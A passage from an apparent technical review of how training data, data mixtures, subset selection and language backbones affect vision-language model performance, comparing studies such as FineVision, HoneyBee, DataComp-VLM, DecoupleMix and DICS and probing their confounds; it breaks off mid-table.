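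where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If the variation is spread equally over k directions, the ratio is k. If one direction dominates, the ratio is close to 1. FineVision scores 183, Cambrian-7M 153, The Cauldron 129 and LLaVA-OneVision 87, which is the same order as the benchmark results. Four datasets are too few to establish that balance caused the differences, and the datasets also differ in their questions and answers.

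Unlike the earlier collections, FineVision includes screenshots paired with the actions needed to operate a computer or phone. The researchers fine-tuned three models on a set of such examples and tested them on ScreenSpot-V2, a benchmark for finding items on a screen. The FineVision model scored 0.48. A model with the same architecture but different earlier training scored 0.24, and one more than four times as large scored 0.41. The fine-tuning examples were already part of FineVision, so its model had extra training on them. As with DatologyAI's grounding results, data made the most difference where models trained on the alternative dataset had barely learned the skill.

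### Filtering by quality and by usefulness

Wiedmann and colleagues also tried to improve FineVision by keeping only its best examples. They had language models and VLMs rate every question and answer from 1 to 5 on criteria such as formatting, relevance and whether the question required the image. Training on the highly rated examples was generally no better than training on everything, and when the researchers applied all the criteria together, the full dataset gave the best result. Farina and colleagues similarly found that mixing matters more than filtering. DatologyAI's results do not contradict this, because filtering was only one of its four changes.

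Selecting examples by their effect on the model has produced better results. In *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) scored each training example by how closely the change it would make to a model's parameters matched the changes that would help on a varied set of validation tasks. They grouped the tasks by how the model learned them, chose the highest-scoring examples for each group and trained on the groups in sequence. A 256-million-parameter model trained on 5% of the original instruction data reached 107.1% of the average score it achieved with the full dataset. The method also beat full-data training on a 7-billion-parameter model.

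The result is strong evidence that much instruction data is redundant or even harmful, but the experiment isn't a pure test of data. The researchers also put the selected examples in a deliberate order, which changes the training method, and took their validation tasks from MMT-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the final evaluation.

### Data for visual reasoning

Reasoning datasets pair an image and a question with a worked solution. To isolate the effect of the images and questions, Bansal, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, took up to 50,000 image-question pairs from each of six public datasets and had Llama 4 Scout write all the solutions. They then fine-tuned the same 3B and 8B models on each resulting dataset. The average score over both models and five benchmarks ranged from 36.0 to 40.1 across the six sources.

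Combining sources did not help. The researchers mixed the best two sources, the best four and all six, keeping each mixture the same size as the single best source. The mixtures averaged 38.2 to 38.6, below the 40.1 of the best source alone. A broader mixture can dilute good data, at least for a narrow set of mathematical and scientific tests.

Bansal and colleagues also tried nine ways of improving the best source, and seven of them lowered the average score. Removing questions that a model could answer without the image reduced it to 36.5. Adding text-only reasoning problems raised it the most, to 43.1, and placing a description of the image before each solution raised it to 41.4. The amount of training differed between these comparisons because the researchers always made five passes through the data, so removing examples shortened training and adding them lengthened it.

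Their final dataset, HoneyBee, has 2.5 million examples. The table shows the average over ten benchmarks before and after fine-tuning on it.

| | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.9 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| After training on HoneyBee | 36.2 | 46.2 | 49.8 |
| Gain | 10.3 | 12.4 | 15.2 |

As in DatologyAI's experiment, the fine-tuned 1B model beat the original 8B model, but fine-tuning widened the gap between the two sizes from 8.7 to 13.6 points. The gains are not purely due to better data, because the models in the first row did not receive an equal amount of extra training on other data. The original models also had little practice writing out solutions, so part of the gain may come from learning to reason step by step before answering.

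Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) later fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on several competing datasets in *MMFineReason*. The model initially averaged 67.6 on their 14 benchmarks. Fine-tuning on two existing datasets, MMR1 and HoneyBee, lowered the average to 67.4 and 65.1 respectively, while their own dataset, also called MMFineReason, raised it to 75.0. The paper's headline lead over HoneyBee is 10.6 points, but in that comparison only the MMFineReason model also received reinforcement learning. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the lead is 9.9 points.

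Training on HoneyBee raised one 8B model's score by 15.2 points and lowered another's by 2.5. The two studies used different benchmarks, but a reversal this large suggests that a dataset's value depends on what the model can already do. Bansal and colleagues began with a model that had little training in written reasoning, whereas Qwen3-VL had already gone through extensive post-training. HoneyBee's solutions came from an older model and may have been worse than those Qwen3-VL could produce itself.

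MMFineReason is distinctive mainly for its solutions. About 72% of its examples use questions from MMR1, so new questions probably explain little of its advantage over that dataset. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, a far larger relative of the model being trained, generated new solutions to all the questions, and the researchers discarded those with wrong answers. The solutions average 2,910 tokens, compared with 1,063 in HoneyBee. The better score could therefore reflect a stronger teacher, more training tokens or a tendency to reason at greater length during the test, all of which can change at once even when an experiment changes only the dataset.

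The number of examples mattered much less. Lin and colleagues had a 4B model attempt every question four times and kept only the questions it never got right. Training on the remaining 123,000 examples, 7% of the dataset, gave a score of 73.3.

Supervised fine-tuning on MMFineReason raised the 2B model's score from 53.9 to 63.1, the 4B model's from 63.5 to 73.2 and the 8B model's from 67.6 to 75.0. The 4B model passed Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, Alibaba's reasoning version of the 8B model, which scored 72.5. But the gap between the 2B and 8B models shrank only from 13.7 to 11.9 points. HoneyBee widened the size gap, so training small and large models on the same data left most of the original gap in both studies.

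### Image classification

An earlier case shows that missing data can look like a design flaw. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) reports that VLMs such as GPT-4V and LLaVA did much worse than CLIP on standard tests like ImageNet, which require naming the main object in a photograph. Many VLMs used CLIP as their vision encoder and had far more parameters than CLIP, so adding a language model seemed to have made recognition worse.

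The researchers found that information about the object was still present inside the VLM and had not been lost between the encoder and the backbone, but the model needed enough training examples to turn it into the right name. The more often a category appeared in a VLM's training data, the more accurately the model recognised it. That correlation alone would be weak evidence, because common categories may also be easier to recognise, so the researchers added classification data to the training set. With enough of it, VLMs matched the accuracy of the best dedicated classifiers. One such model also improved by 11.8% on ImageWikiQA, a new question-answering test, so the benefit extended beyond naming objects.

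Adding training examples fixed the problem for the categories they covered. This depended on an encoder that already distinguished those categories, and more question-and-answer data would be less likely to help where the encoder does not capture the relevant detail.

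## Experiments that vary mixture, sample count and model size together

DatologyAI trained all its models on 25 billion tokens, so its results don't show whether the same curated data would help more or less in a longer run. This matters to developers because they often choose a mixture using short, cheap runs and then use it in an expensive one. Two projects from 2026 varied mixture, training length and model size together. They at first appear to disagree about whether small runs can identify the right mixture for large ones.

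### DataComp-VLM

DataComp-VLM compares datasets that participants build from a common pool of 6 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the longest training run uses. Participants decide how to filter, mix, format and sample the pool, and Farina and colleagues score the resulting models on up to 52 benchmarks in nine domains.

These experiments require a lot of compute. EuroHPC JU awarded the project 82,500 node hours on the Leonardo supercomputer. According to the model card for mlfoundations' *dcvlm-2b-model*, training one 2B model on 25 billion tokens took about 640 H100 hours. An 8B model trained on 200 billion tokens needs 32 times as much compute by the 6ND estimate, or roughly 20,000 H100 hours for a single mixture. Few developers would have enough compute to compare many mixtures at that scale.

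The main finding is that mixtures made up mostly of instruction data have an advantage over mixtures made up mostly of captions, and that this advantage widens with scale. The mixture that Farina and colleagues settled on, DCVLM-Baseline, is 70% instruction data, 15% plain text, 10% captioned images and 5% interleaved documents. A 200-billion-token run therefore includes 140 billion tokens of instruction data and 20 billion of captions. The team also released a more balanced dataset of the same size.

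Benchmarks consist of questions, so a model trained on instruction data, which pairs questions with answers, has an advantage over one trained on captions. If that advantage came only from learning the answer format, it should appear early and then level off, since a model can learn a format from relatively few examples. An advantage that keeps growing suggests that models also learn something about images from instruction data that they don't learn from captions.

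Even so, the comparison may favour instruction data. mlfoundations describes the 2B model as a base model, a starting point for further fine-tuning. Developers who begin with a caption-heavy mixture would normally add instruction tuning later, which could narrow the performance gap. One of the project's questions was whether the benefits of curation persist through instruction tuning, and a comparison between base models cannot answer it.

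### The growing lead over FineVision

Farina and colleagues compared DCVLM-Baseline with FineVision, the open dataset assembled by Wiedmann and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy on the 33 core tasks at two scales.

| | 2B model, 25 billion tokens | 8B model, 200 billion tokens | Gain from scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineVision | 50.6 | 58.2 | 7.6 |
| DCVLM-Baseline | 51.7 | 63.6 | 11.9 |
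| Lead of DCVLM-Baseline | 1.1 | 5.4 | |

The choice between these datasets appeared to matter little at the smaller scale but made a difference of more than five points at the larger one.

The lowest and highest scores in the table are 13.0 points apart. Averaging over the two orders in which data and scale can be changed, as with DatologyAI's results, attributes 3.25 points to data and 9.75 to scale. Data therefore accounts for a quarter of the gap, compared with about two thirds in DatologyAI's experiment. These results are compatible because DatologyAI increased only the number of parameters, while here the token budget also grew eightfold, and FineVision is probably a stronger baseline than the dataset DatologyAI started from. A claim such as "data explains most of the gap" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the two datasets and the range of scale.

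The average for the 2B models also hides large differences between skills.

| | FineVision | DCVLM-Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General understanding | 55.3 | 62.3 | +7.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.6 | 60.5 | −2.1 |
| Text recognition and charts | 51.9 | 45.8 | −6.1 |
| Vision-centric tasks | 45.8 | 47.3 | +1.5 |
| Multilingual tasks | 40.6 | 44.2 | +3.6 |
| Text-only tasks | 46.3 | 47.8 | +1.5 |

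The datasets tie at about 54 when the multilingual and text-only tasks are excluded and the other four categories have equal weight. FineVision is the better choice for a developer building a document reader at this scale. When one dataset has a higher average score, much of its apparent advantage in quality comes from dividing training differently between skills.

### Repeated examples and the value of filtering

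Part of the widening lead may come from dataset size rather than mixture, because a longer run repeats a smaller dataset more often. If each of FineVision's 24 million examples takes 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, which is plausible for images split into tiles, the whole dataset contains 24 to 48 billion tokens. A 25-billion-token run would then use each example about once at most, while a 200-billion-token run would repeat the dataset four to eight times. DCVLM-Baseline draws on a much larger pool, so some of its extra gain from scale could come from having more distinct examples. However, an instruction-heavy mixture can also start repeating examples early, because instruction data is usually much scarcer than captioned web images.

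Repetition also affects how strictly a developer should filter. Goyal (2024) argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that curation should depend on the available compute. LAION, a large collection of web captions, contains just 10% of the original crawl, mainly the pairs whose image and text matched best according to CLIP. Developers generally train for several passes on data filtered this way.

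Suppose a pool contains 100 billion tokens and a strict filter keeps the best 10 billion. In a run of 10 billion tokens, the model sees only the best examples, once each. In a run of 200 billion, it sees them 20 times each, whereas without the filter it would see every example in the pool twice. At some point the model learns more from a new mediocre example than from another repeat of a good one. This could be one reason filtering had less effect than mixing in DataComp-VLM's experiments. Another possible reason is that many of the 160 source datasets had probably been filtered before they entered DataComp-VLM's pool.

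### DecoupleMix's two-level search

Training a large model on every candidate mixture is impractical, so ByteDance's DecoupleMix searches for a good mixture with small runs and reuses it for the large model. Xie and colleagues first decide how much of the token budget to give each category of data, then how to divide each category's budget among its datasets. Their eight categories are captions, text recognition, object location, science and mathematics, interleaved material, general questions about images, computer interfaces and plain text. These follow skills more closely than DataComp-VLM's four types do.

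The search over categories begins with the average of several published recipes. The researchers vary the share of one category, adjust the others in proportion, train a model for each candidate value and keep the best value. They then move to the next category and continue until the shares stop changing. With five candidate values for each of the eight categories, a round takes 40 training runs, whereas trying every combination would take 390,625. However, changing one share at a time can miss a combination that works only when two shares change together.

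Within a category, the researchers use a formula instead of training runs. A judge model, Seed-1.6, rates the quality and difficulty of 150 examples from each dataset. The quality score gives most weight to factual accuracy and the absence of invented details. The difficulty score is higher for examples that require connecting the picture with the text or using prior knowledge. The judge's ratings correlated with those of three human experts at 0.82 for quality and 0.75 for difficulty, but this check used only ten examples, so the true agreement could be much weaker.

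The method then chooses weights w₁, …, wₙ for the n datasets in the category to maximise

Σ wᵢ(αqᵢ + βdᵢ) − γ Σ wᵢ log wᵢ,

where qᵢ and dᵢ are the quality and difficulty of dataset i, and the weights add up to 1. The first sum rewards high-scoring datasets. The second term is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when all the weights are equal, so it rewards spreading the budget. The constants α, β and γ set the balance between these aims. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best weights without getting stuck at a merely local optimum.

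Without limits on individual weights, the solution makes each weight proportional to exp((αqᵢ + βdᵢ)/γ). If two datasets have combined scores of 4 and 3, the higher-scoring one receives 73% of the budget with γ = 1, 98% with γ = 0.25, and 52% with γ = 10. Choosing purely by score corresponds to a γ close to zero.

Each weight also has an upper limit to prevent repetition, so a dataset never supplies more tokens than it contains. The mixture within a category can therefore change with the training budget. A dataset of 100 million tokens can fill 20% of a category's budget of 500 million, but at most 5% of a budget of 2 billion. As the budget approaches the total amount of data in the category, the method has to use all of the data, which is the same as sampling in proportion to size. The advantage of selecting among datasets must therefore disappear as the budget grows, unless the pool grows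 too.

### What the search gained

Xie and colleagues compared their mixture with "stacking", the common practice of pooling all datasets that pass a quality filter and sampling them in proportion to their size. They trained the same 4B model on each and averaged the scores from 16 benchmarks.

| Training tokens | Stacking | DecoupleMix | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 56.6 | 58.2 | 1.6 |
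| 5 billion | 58.2 | 60.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 billion | 59.7 | 61.1 | 1.4 |

The new mixture scored 58.2 with 2.5 billion tokens, while stacking needed 5 billion to reach the same score. Improving the mixture therefore raised the score about as much as doubling the training data. This result does not depend on PuzzleVQA, the volatile pattern test that distorted ByteDance's comparison with Qwen3-VL-2B. Without that test, the new mixture at 2.5 billion tokens scores slightly higher than stacking at 5 billion.

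The saving looks smaller as a share of total training. Before any of these runs, the model's connector was trained on 8 billion tokens of captioned images. Including that stage, the totals are 10.5 and 13 billion tokens, although a developer can reuse the trained connector for many experiments.

The paper gives one average for each setting and no measure of variation between training runs. The leads are not much larger than the variation between seeds that DatologyAI measured on its own model, so chance could explain much of any single lead. The consistency of the results makes a real effect more likely. The new mixture also led on a 32B model, by 62.7 to 61.5, and scored higher on 13 of the 16 benchmarks.

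A further experiment at 2.5 billion tokens shows the source of the gain. The researchers changed only the shares of the categories and kept sampling within each category in proportion to size.

| Shares of the categories | Choice within categories | Average | Average without PuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | By size | 56.6 | 58.4 |
| Bee recipe | By size | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 recipe | By size | 57.0 | 58.7 |
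| DecoupleMix search | By size | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| DecoupleMix search | By formula | 58.2 | 59.5 |

The search over categories added half a point, all of it from PuzzleVQA, and the resulting mixture scored only 0.1 points above the published LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 recipe. On the other 15 benchmarks, the searched shares did no better than stacking, and the whole gain came from the formula for choosing within categories. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of validation tasks, so the search may have selected its shares on the same benchmarks used to measure the result. A search done that way can easily produce shares that suit one volatile test.

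The formula's lead over sampling by size was larger in a shorter run: 2.7 points at 1 billion tokens, compared with 1.1 at 2.5 billion. With 1 billion tokens and fixed category shares, sampling by size averaged 46.0, weighting by quality alone 47.1 and the full formula 48.7. Over a third of the full formula's gain came from InfoVQA, a test of reading infographics, where the score rose from 31.5 to 47.1. Two budgets are too few to establish a trend, but the lead should shrink if good datasets run out as the budget grows.

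### Whether the two projects conflict

Xie and colleagues conclude that the best ratios from small runs transfer to larger ones, whereas Farina and colleagues found that the advantage of one mixture over another changes with scale. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Xie and colleagues' experiments support a weaker claim about transfer. They searched for ratios at 2.5 billion tokens and reused them at 5 and 10 billion tokens and on the 32B model. They did not repeat the search at the larger scales, so their results show that the mixture still beat stacking there, but not that it was still the best mixture.

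A recipe tuned in small runs can have a larger lead over a weak baseline in large runs even when it is no longer the best choice. Suppose a model loses 50 × (s − s*)² points when the share of instruction data is s and the best share is s*. In small runs the best share is 0.5, and a search finds it. Stacking, the baseline, uses 0.3 and loses 2 points. In large runs the best share is 0.7, so the recipe found by the search loses 2 points and stacking loses 8. The recipe's lead has grown from 2 points to 6.

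The two projects also differed in their token budgets and in what they varied. DataComp-VLM's budgets run from 6.25 to 200 billion tokens, while DecoupleMix's comparisons with stacking run from 2.5 to 10 billion, so they overlap only at the bottom of DataComp-VLM's range. ByteDance trained its final 4B model on 80 billion tokens but did no matching run on stacked data. DataComp-VLM's finding concerns the balance between captions and instruction data, whereas DecoupleMix adjusts the share of data for each skill, starting from an average of recipes that had already worked for others.

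ByteDance's separate caption stage may also matter. A new connector first has to learn how the encoder's vectors correspond to words, and captions are well suited to this. If captions are most useful early on, a caption-heavy mixture could do better than other mixtures in short runs but worse in long ones. ByteDance's models had already seen 8 billion tokens of captions before the search began, so the search would have missed such a reversal.

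A developer who chooses a mixture from small runs needs the ranking of mixtures to hold at larger scale. If instruction-heavy data leads slightly in a small run and by more in a large one, the developer still chooses the right mixture and only underestimates its value. The choice is wrong if the curves cross. DecoupleMix gives some assurance that the ranking holds for modest changes in mixture over a fourfold range of tokens, but much less for a large shift between types of data over the 32-fold range that DataComp-VLM covers.

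Both projects suggest that once developers have removed the worst material, deciding how much of each source to use helps more than filtering further. Farina and colleagues rank mixing above filtering. DecoupleMix seems to give quality a larger role, since most of its gain came from a formula that uses quality scores. However, the formula weights whole datasets and also rewards difficulty and variety, and the stacked data it beat had already passed a quality filter.

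### When a fraction of the data is enough

Another way to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its content is to train a model on a small part of a dataset and compare it with one trained on the whole. *CLIVO* (2026), which studies mixing at a fixed data budget, notes that large instruction collections cover many tasks but also contain wrong answers and invented details that can harm a model. Earlier work showed that models trained on carefully selected subsets could match those trained on the full data.

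Sina's *给AI训练数据做一次“体检”，用四分之一的数据打赢全量数据* (2026) describes DICS, a recent data selection method from Alibaba. DICS gives each training example two scores. One measures how much the image helps a model predict the answer, by comparing the model's error with and without the image. A question such as "What does Lifebuoy sell?" scores poorly because a model can answer "soap" without the image. The other measures how well a model can reconstruct the question from the image and the answer, which exposes answers unrelated to the question. An example's final score is the lower of the two, so it must do well on both. DICS then selects high-scoring examples that differ from one another as much as possible.

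The DICS experiments used LLaVA-1.5-665K, a set of 665,000 instruction examples, with a 7B model and 12 benchmarks. The results are percentages of the score reached with the full dataset.

| Training data | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Full dataset | 100.00 |
| Random quarter | 96.69 |
| Quarter with the best image-text match (CLIP score) | 98.66 |
| Quarter chosen by perplexity | 89.85 |
| Quarter chosen by DICS | 101.40 |

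If the full dataset gave an average of 60, the DICS subset would score about 60.8 and the random quarter 58.0. The DICS subset's gain over the full dataset is too small to mean much, but it matches the full dataset with only a quarter of the examples. Discarding three quarters of the dataset at random lowered the score by only about 3%, so most of these examples added little to what the model learned from the others.

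Four of the eight competing methods that Sina lists did worse than random selection, including one that chose by text length. This fits the weak results of filtering in DataComp-VLM and FineVision. Even a sensible criterion can work on one dataset and fail on another. DICS gives higher scores to questions that require the image, and selecting by that score alone gave 101.02% of full performance. In the HoneyBee experiments, however, removing questions that a model could answer without the image lowered the average by 3.6 points.

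Variety seems to account for part of DICS's success. Selecting the highest-scoring quarter of the dataset without regard to variety gave 100.40%. The best result, 103.15%, came from keeping about half of the dataset. For targets below one half, DICS first forms a pool of high scorers twice as large as the target, so the pool approaches the entire dataset as the target approaches one half. Near the best result, filtering by quality score therefore removes very little data, and the selection depends mainly on variety.

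These results apply to instruction tuning on a particular collection and don't imply that developers can discard three quarters of any training data. When the Alibaba team applied DICS to a collection of 6 million examples, the model reached 94.52% of InternVL3's performance using less than a quarter as much data as InternVL3's developers had. That is a large saving in data but also a large loss in performance. In earlier training stages, more data can continue to help even a small model. *Scalable Vision Language Model Training via High Quality Data Curation* (2025) reports that a 2B model kept improving as pretraining grew to 131 billion tokens.

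The same paper found that performance usually rose with the logarithm of the amount of instruction data, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Stacking followed this pattern in ByteDance's experiment, gaining 1.6 points from one doubling and 1.5 from the next. Training in several stages on data of increasing quality made the rise nearly linear, but the staging changed the order of training as well as the data.

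*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that the vision encoder EVA-CLIP, trained on over 2 billion web samples, did not outperform DINOv2, trained on 142 million curated images, at distinguishing similar categories. The study attributes this to data quality. But EVA-CLIP learns from images with captions, while DINOv2 learns from images alone, so the training objective could equally explain the result.

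### Skills that more of the same data does not supply

Selecting a subset can remove redundant examples, but it cannot add information the dataset lacks. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that image captions have a reporting bias, meaning that people describing a picture systematically leave out what seems obvious or irrelevant. They write "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left, or "a group of cats" without saying how many, and they almost never write "there are no parrots". Collecting more captions from the same kind of writer reproduces the omissions.

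The researchers measured this by searching training data for words associated with four skills. They then read 100 matches for each skill in each collection to see how many described something visible, since a phrase like "right of way" contains the word "right" but doesn't describe position. The table shows their estimates of the percentage of examples that exercise each skill.

| | Spatial relations | Counting | Negation | Time |
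|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO (captions by annotators) | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo training data | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. Colours are also easier to learn than "before", because black shoes and a black horse share a visible property, whereas scenes "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

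Kamath and colleagues tested models on four sets of 200 to 800 questions, one set per skill. Open-source models scored 54 points below humans on average. Increasing the data or the number of parameters didn't close the gap, and extrapolation suggested that CLIP would need an impractical amount of either to reach human performance. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help, which suggests that the omissions aren't limited to English captions.

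The scaling experiments used models like CLIP, which do not generate text, and this weakens the conclusion for VLMs that do. The training method could also explain the models' failures with spatial language. About 0.1% of the 2 billion captions contain spatial language, which is still about 2 million examples, so the models were not short of examples in absolute terms. CLIP's training only requires it to tell an image's caption from the others in the batch, and it can usually do that from the objects alone, without learning left from right. Other researchers have blamed this objective for the same failures and added harder wrong captions to each batch.

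Still, changing the data did help. For the same COCO photographs, the data-collection instructions for LLaVA and Molmo produced two to three times as many examples of counting and spatial relations as COCO's own instructions. Kamath and colleagues wrote further instructions that also elicited examples of negation and time, and fine-tuning on the resulting data improved the models' reasoning. Apart from object location, DatologyAI's curated data brought its largest gains on tests of spatial understanding.

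Reporting bias may also help explain why instruction-heavy mixtures scale better in DataComp-VLM. A caption writer has no reason to count the people in a photograph, but someone answering "How many people are there?" has to count them. Additional instruction examples can therefore teach skills that additional captions mostly leave out. Neither study tests this explanation directly, which would mean comparing captions that state counts and positions with question-and-answer pairs containing the same facts.

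## What the language backbone and its pretraining contribute

Most of the experiments so far changed the image-text data and kept the language backbone the same. In *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, Li and colleagues instead changed the backbone, along with its text pretraining, and kept the image-text data the same.

The team, from Meituan and Tsinghua University, trained more than 150 VLMs built on 34 language models from seven families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Every VLM had the same SigLIP encoder, type of connector, image-text training data and two training stages. The project used 25,000 GPU-days. The team wanted to predict a VLM's average score on 35 benchmarks from its backbone's performance on text alone.

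### From parameter count to a capability score

The usual starting point is a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's training loss (its error in predicting the next token) from size and data:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of image-text data in billions of tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The equation worked well within the Falcon3 family, from 1 to 10 billion parameters, but not across families. Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B have almost the same number of parameters, so the equation predicts almost the same loss for both, yet the VLMs built on them followed clearly different curves.

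The equation leaves out text pretraining. Its amount is rarely public, so Li and colleagues estimated its effect from test results. They scored every backbone on a large set of text benchmarks, which they reduced to 40 by merging related tests and dropping redundant ones. They then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the few directions in which the backbones' scores differ most. Three directions accounted for over 95% of the variation. The capability score S is a weighted sum of a backbone's positions along these directions:

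S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃, with w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = 1.

A backbone with average text scores has an S of zero. The researchers chose the weights to best predict VLM performance, so S measures the part of text ability that correlates with good results on images.

Earlier work had found that such scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, S ≈ θ·log C + ν. Compute therefore grows exponentially with S, and a·e^(−αS) can replace the size term a/N^α. On the Falcon3 and Llama-3.2 families, this change cut the average error in predicted loss from 0.0383 to 0.0087.

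The substitution is inexact because θ and ν differ between families. Two backbones trained with equal compute can have different S if one developer used better text or a better training method. This is why S works across families, but it also means the law does not identify which of these made a backbone strong.

For benchmark accuracy, Li and colleagues used a simpler equation:

P = A·S + (B₀ − Bₘ·S)·ln D + P₀.

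P is the average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The term A·S, which the paper calls transfer, is the contribution of the backbone's text ability. The expression in brackets is the absorption rate, or how much the model gains from more image-text data. If Bₘ is positive, stronger backbones gain less from each doubling of the data. P₀ is a baseline that covers things like correct guesses.

### How well the law predicts new backbones

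Across the 32 backbones used for fitting, the predictions were off by 1.3 percentage points on average. The researchers held out the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B, which are much larger than any backbone in the fit. The average error over each version's training runs was 2.1 points for the base version and 0.4 points for the instruction-tuned one.

Li and colleagues also refitted the law four times, each time leaving out one family (Qwen3, DeepSeek, Falcon3 or Gemma-2) and then predicting its results. Most predictions were close to the observed scores, though a few checkpoints had noticeable errors, and the law ranked the sizes within each family correctly. This test is harder than the 72B one in one important respect, because a new family usually comes from a different developer with different text data.

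The law does not depend on a few text benchmarks so similar to the visual ones that predicting from them would be almost circular. When the researchers removed every text benchmark whose correlation with any visual benchmark exceeded 0.9, the error on the 72B models rose from 1.2 to 1.6 points.

The evidence for the interaction between backbone and data is weaker. Dropping the Bₘ term made no real difference for backbones of up to 8 billion parameters. It raised the error from 2.1 to 2.4 points for the 72B base model and from 0.4 to 0.5 points for the 72B instruction-tuned model. Both changes are small, and the two models are closely related.

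The paper also estimates the weight of each text benchmark in S. Higher scores on tests of matching brackets and university-level science raise a backbone's S, while higher scores on a few other tests lower it. Li and colleagues suggest that some developers have tuned their models to those few tests without improving anything that helps with images. The weights are based on correlations, and some are hard to interpret as causal. Knowledge of Hindu mythology has the second-largest positive weight, probably because it indicates broad pretraining. When the researchers varied the benchmarks and model families in the fit, nine of the 40 weights had no stable sign.

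### A better backbone or more image-text data

The fitted values allow a rough comparison between improving the backbone and adding data. For base models, meaning backbones without instruction tuning, A is 0.212 and the mean absorption rate is 0.0161. Doubling the image-text data then adds

0.0161 × ln 2 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 percentage points. Among backbones of up to 8 billion parameters, S runs from −0.369 to 0.339, a spread of 0.708. Moving from the weakest to the strongest adds

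0.212 × 0.708 ≈ 0.150,

or about 15 points. Gaining 15 points from data alone would take more than 13 doublings, over 10,000 times as much data.

The figure of 15 points slightly overstates the difference, because it ignores the Bₘ term. For base models Bₘ is 0.0078, and at 50 billion image-text tokens the difference is

(0.212 − 0.0078 × ln 50) × 0.708 ≈ 0.128,

or about 13 points. Extra data narrows the gap a little, since the weakest backbone gains 1.3 points from each doubling and the strongest 0.9.

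The ratio of 15 to 1.1 illustrates one recipe and isn't general. The spread in S covers models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so it combines differences in size with differences in text pretraining. A developer choosing between two good 8B backbones would see a much smaller effect. The law's typical error of 1.3 points is also about as large as the gain from doubling the data, so the law is more useful for separating strong backbones from weak ones than for deciding whether more data is worth adding.

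Li and colleagues never varied the data mixture, so their result limits what a developer can expect from more of the same image-text data, but not from data with a different composition. DatologyAI's curated dataset raised scores by 12 to 14 points with no increase in tokens, which is as large as the difference across the entire range of backbones here.

The value of extra data also depends on the skill. The researchers fitted the law separately to four groups of benchmarks.

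| Benchmarks | Transfer (A) | Gain from doubling the image-text data (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 0.322 | 1.0 |
| Documents, charts and tables | 0.228 | 1.8 |
| Science and mathematics | 0.212 | 1.2 |
| Avoiding invented details and following instructions | 0.245 | 0.5 |

Document reading gains the most from image-text data, which is plausible because a backbone cannot learn from text what a scanned page looks like. More surprisingly, science and mathematics questions have the lowest transfer coefficient, even though they seem to need the most reasoning and knowledge.

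### Base and instruction-tuned backbones

Many developers start from an instruction-tuned language model, which already follows requests and usually scores higher on text benchmarks than a base model. Li and colleagues conclude that base models are the better choice when image-text data is plentiful.

| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer (A) | 0.212 | 0.254 |
| Mean absorption rate | 0.0161 | 0.0147 |
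| Decline in absorption as S rises (Bₘ) | 0.0078 | 0.0104 |

Instruction-tuned backbones turn text ability into visual performance more readily, but they gain less from each doubling of the data, and that gain shrinks faster as the backbones become more capable. The paper's explanation, which it doesn't test directly, is that instruction tuning fits a model's internal representations so closely to text that they adapt less well to images.

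The practical advantage of base models is uncertain. The difference in absorption is only 0.1 points per doubling. The researchers estimated that, to catch up with the instruction-tuned version, the base version would need 85 billion image-text tokens for Llama-3.2-1B, 235 billion for Gemma-2-9B and 588 billion for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These figures are extrapolations, since the training runs used for tuning batch size ended at around 50 billion tokens. The base version of Qwen3-4B was ahead throughout, while for Falcon3-10B the instruction-tuned version gained more from data.

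An independent comparison, in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, found almost no difference between base and instruction-tuned language backbones. Replacing the older Vicuna-7B with either version of Qwen2-7B raised accuracy on fine-grained classification by 7.5 points.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure of a backbone

The same replacement shows how much backbones of equal size can differ. Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-7B both have about 7 billion parameters, but switching to Qwen2-7B, with the rest of the recipe unchanged, improved general question answering about as much as it improved classification. All the models answered in the required format, so the gain did not come from better formatting.

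A smaller backbone can also be more capable than a larger one. Li and colleagues looked for the best batch size for five backbones. Batch size is the number of examples a model processes before each update, and more capable models trained on more data tend to do best with larger batches. Qwen3-1.7B did better with the larger batch, as expected from the capability score, although Falcon3-3B should need a larger batch based on parameter count. Batch size is only an indirect sign of capability, but the result agrees with the scores of finished models.

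In *LLaVA-MORE*, Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues (2025) trained several backbones with the same encoder, data and settings as LLaVA-1.5, an influential earlier VLM built on Vicuna-7B, and compared the finished models. The table shows results on four of their benchmarks, which cover school science questions, science diagrams, university-level questions and text in photographs.

| Backbone | ScienceQA | AI2D | MMMU | TextVQA |
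|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-3.8B | 71.3 | 61.1 | 38.8 | 54.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 69.0 | 56.4 | 34.2 | 58.2 |
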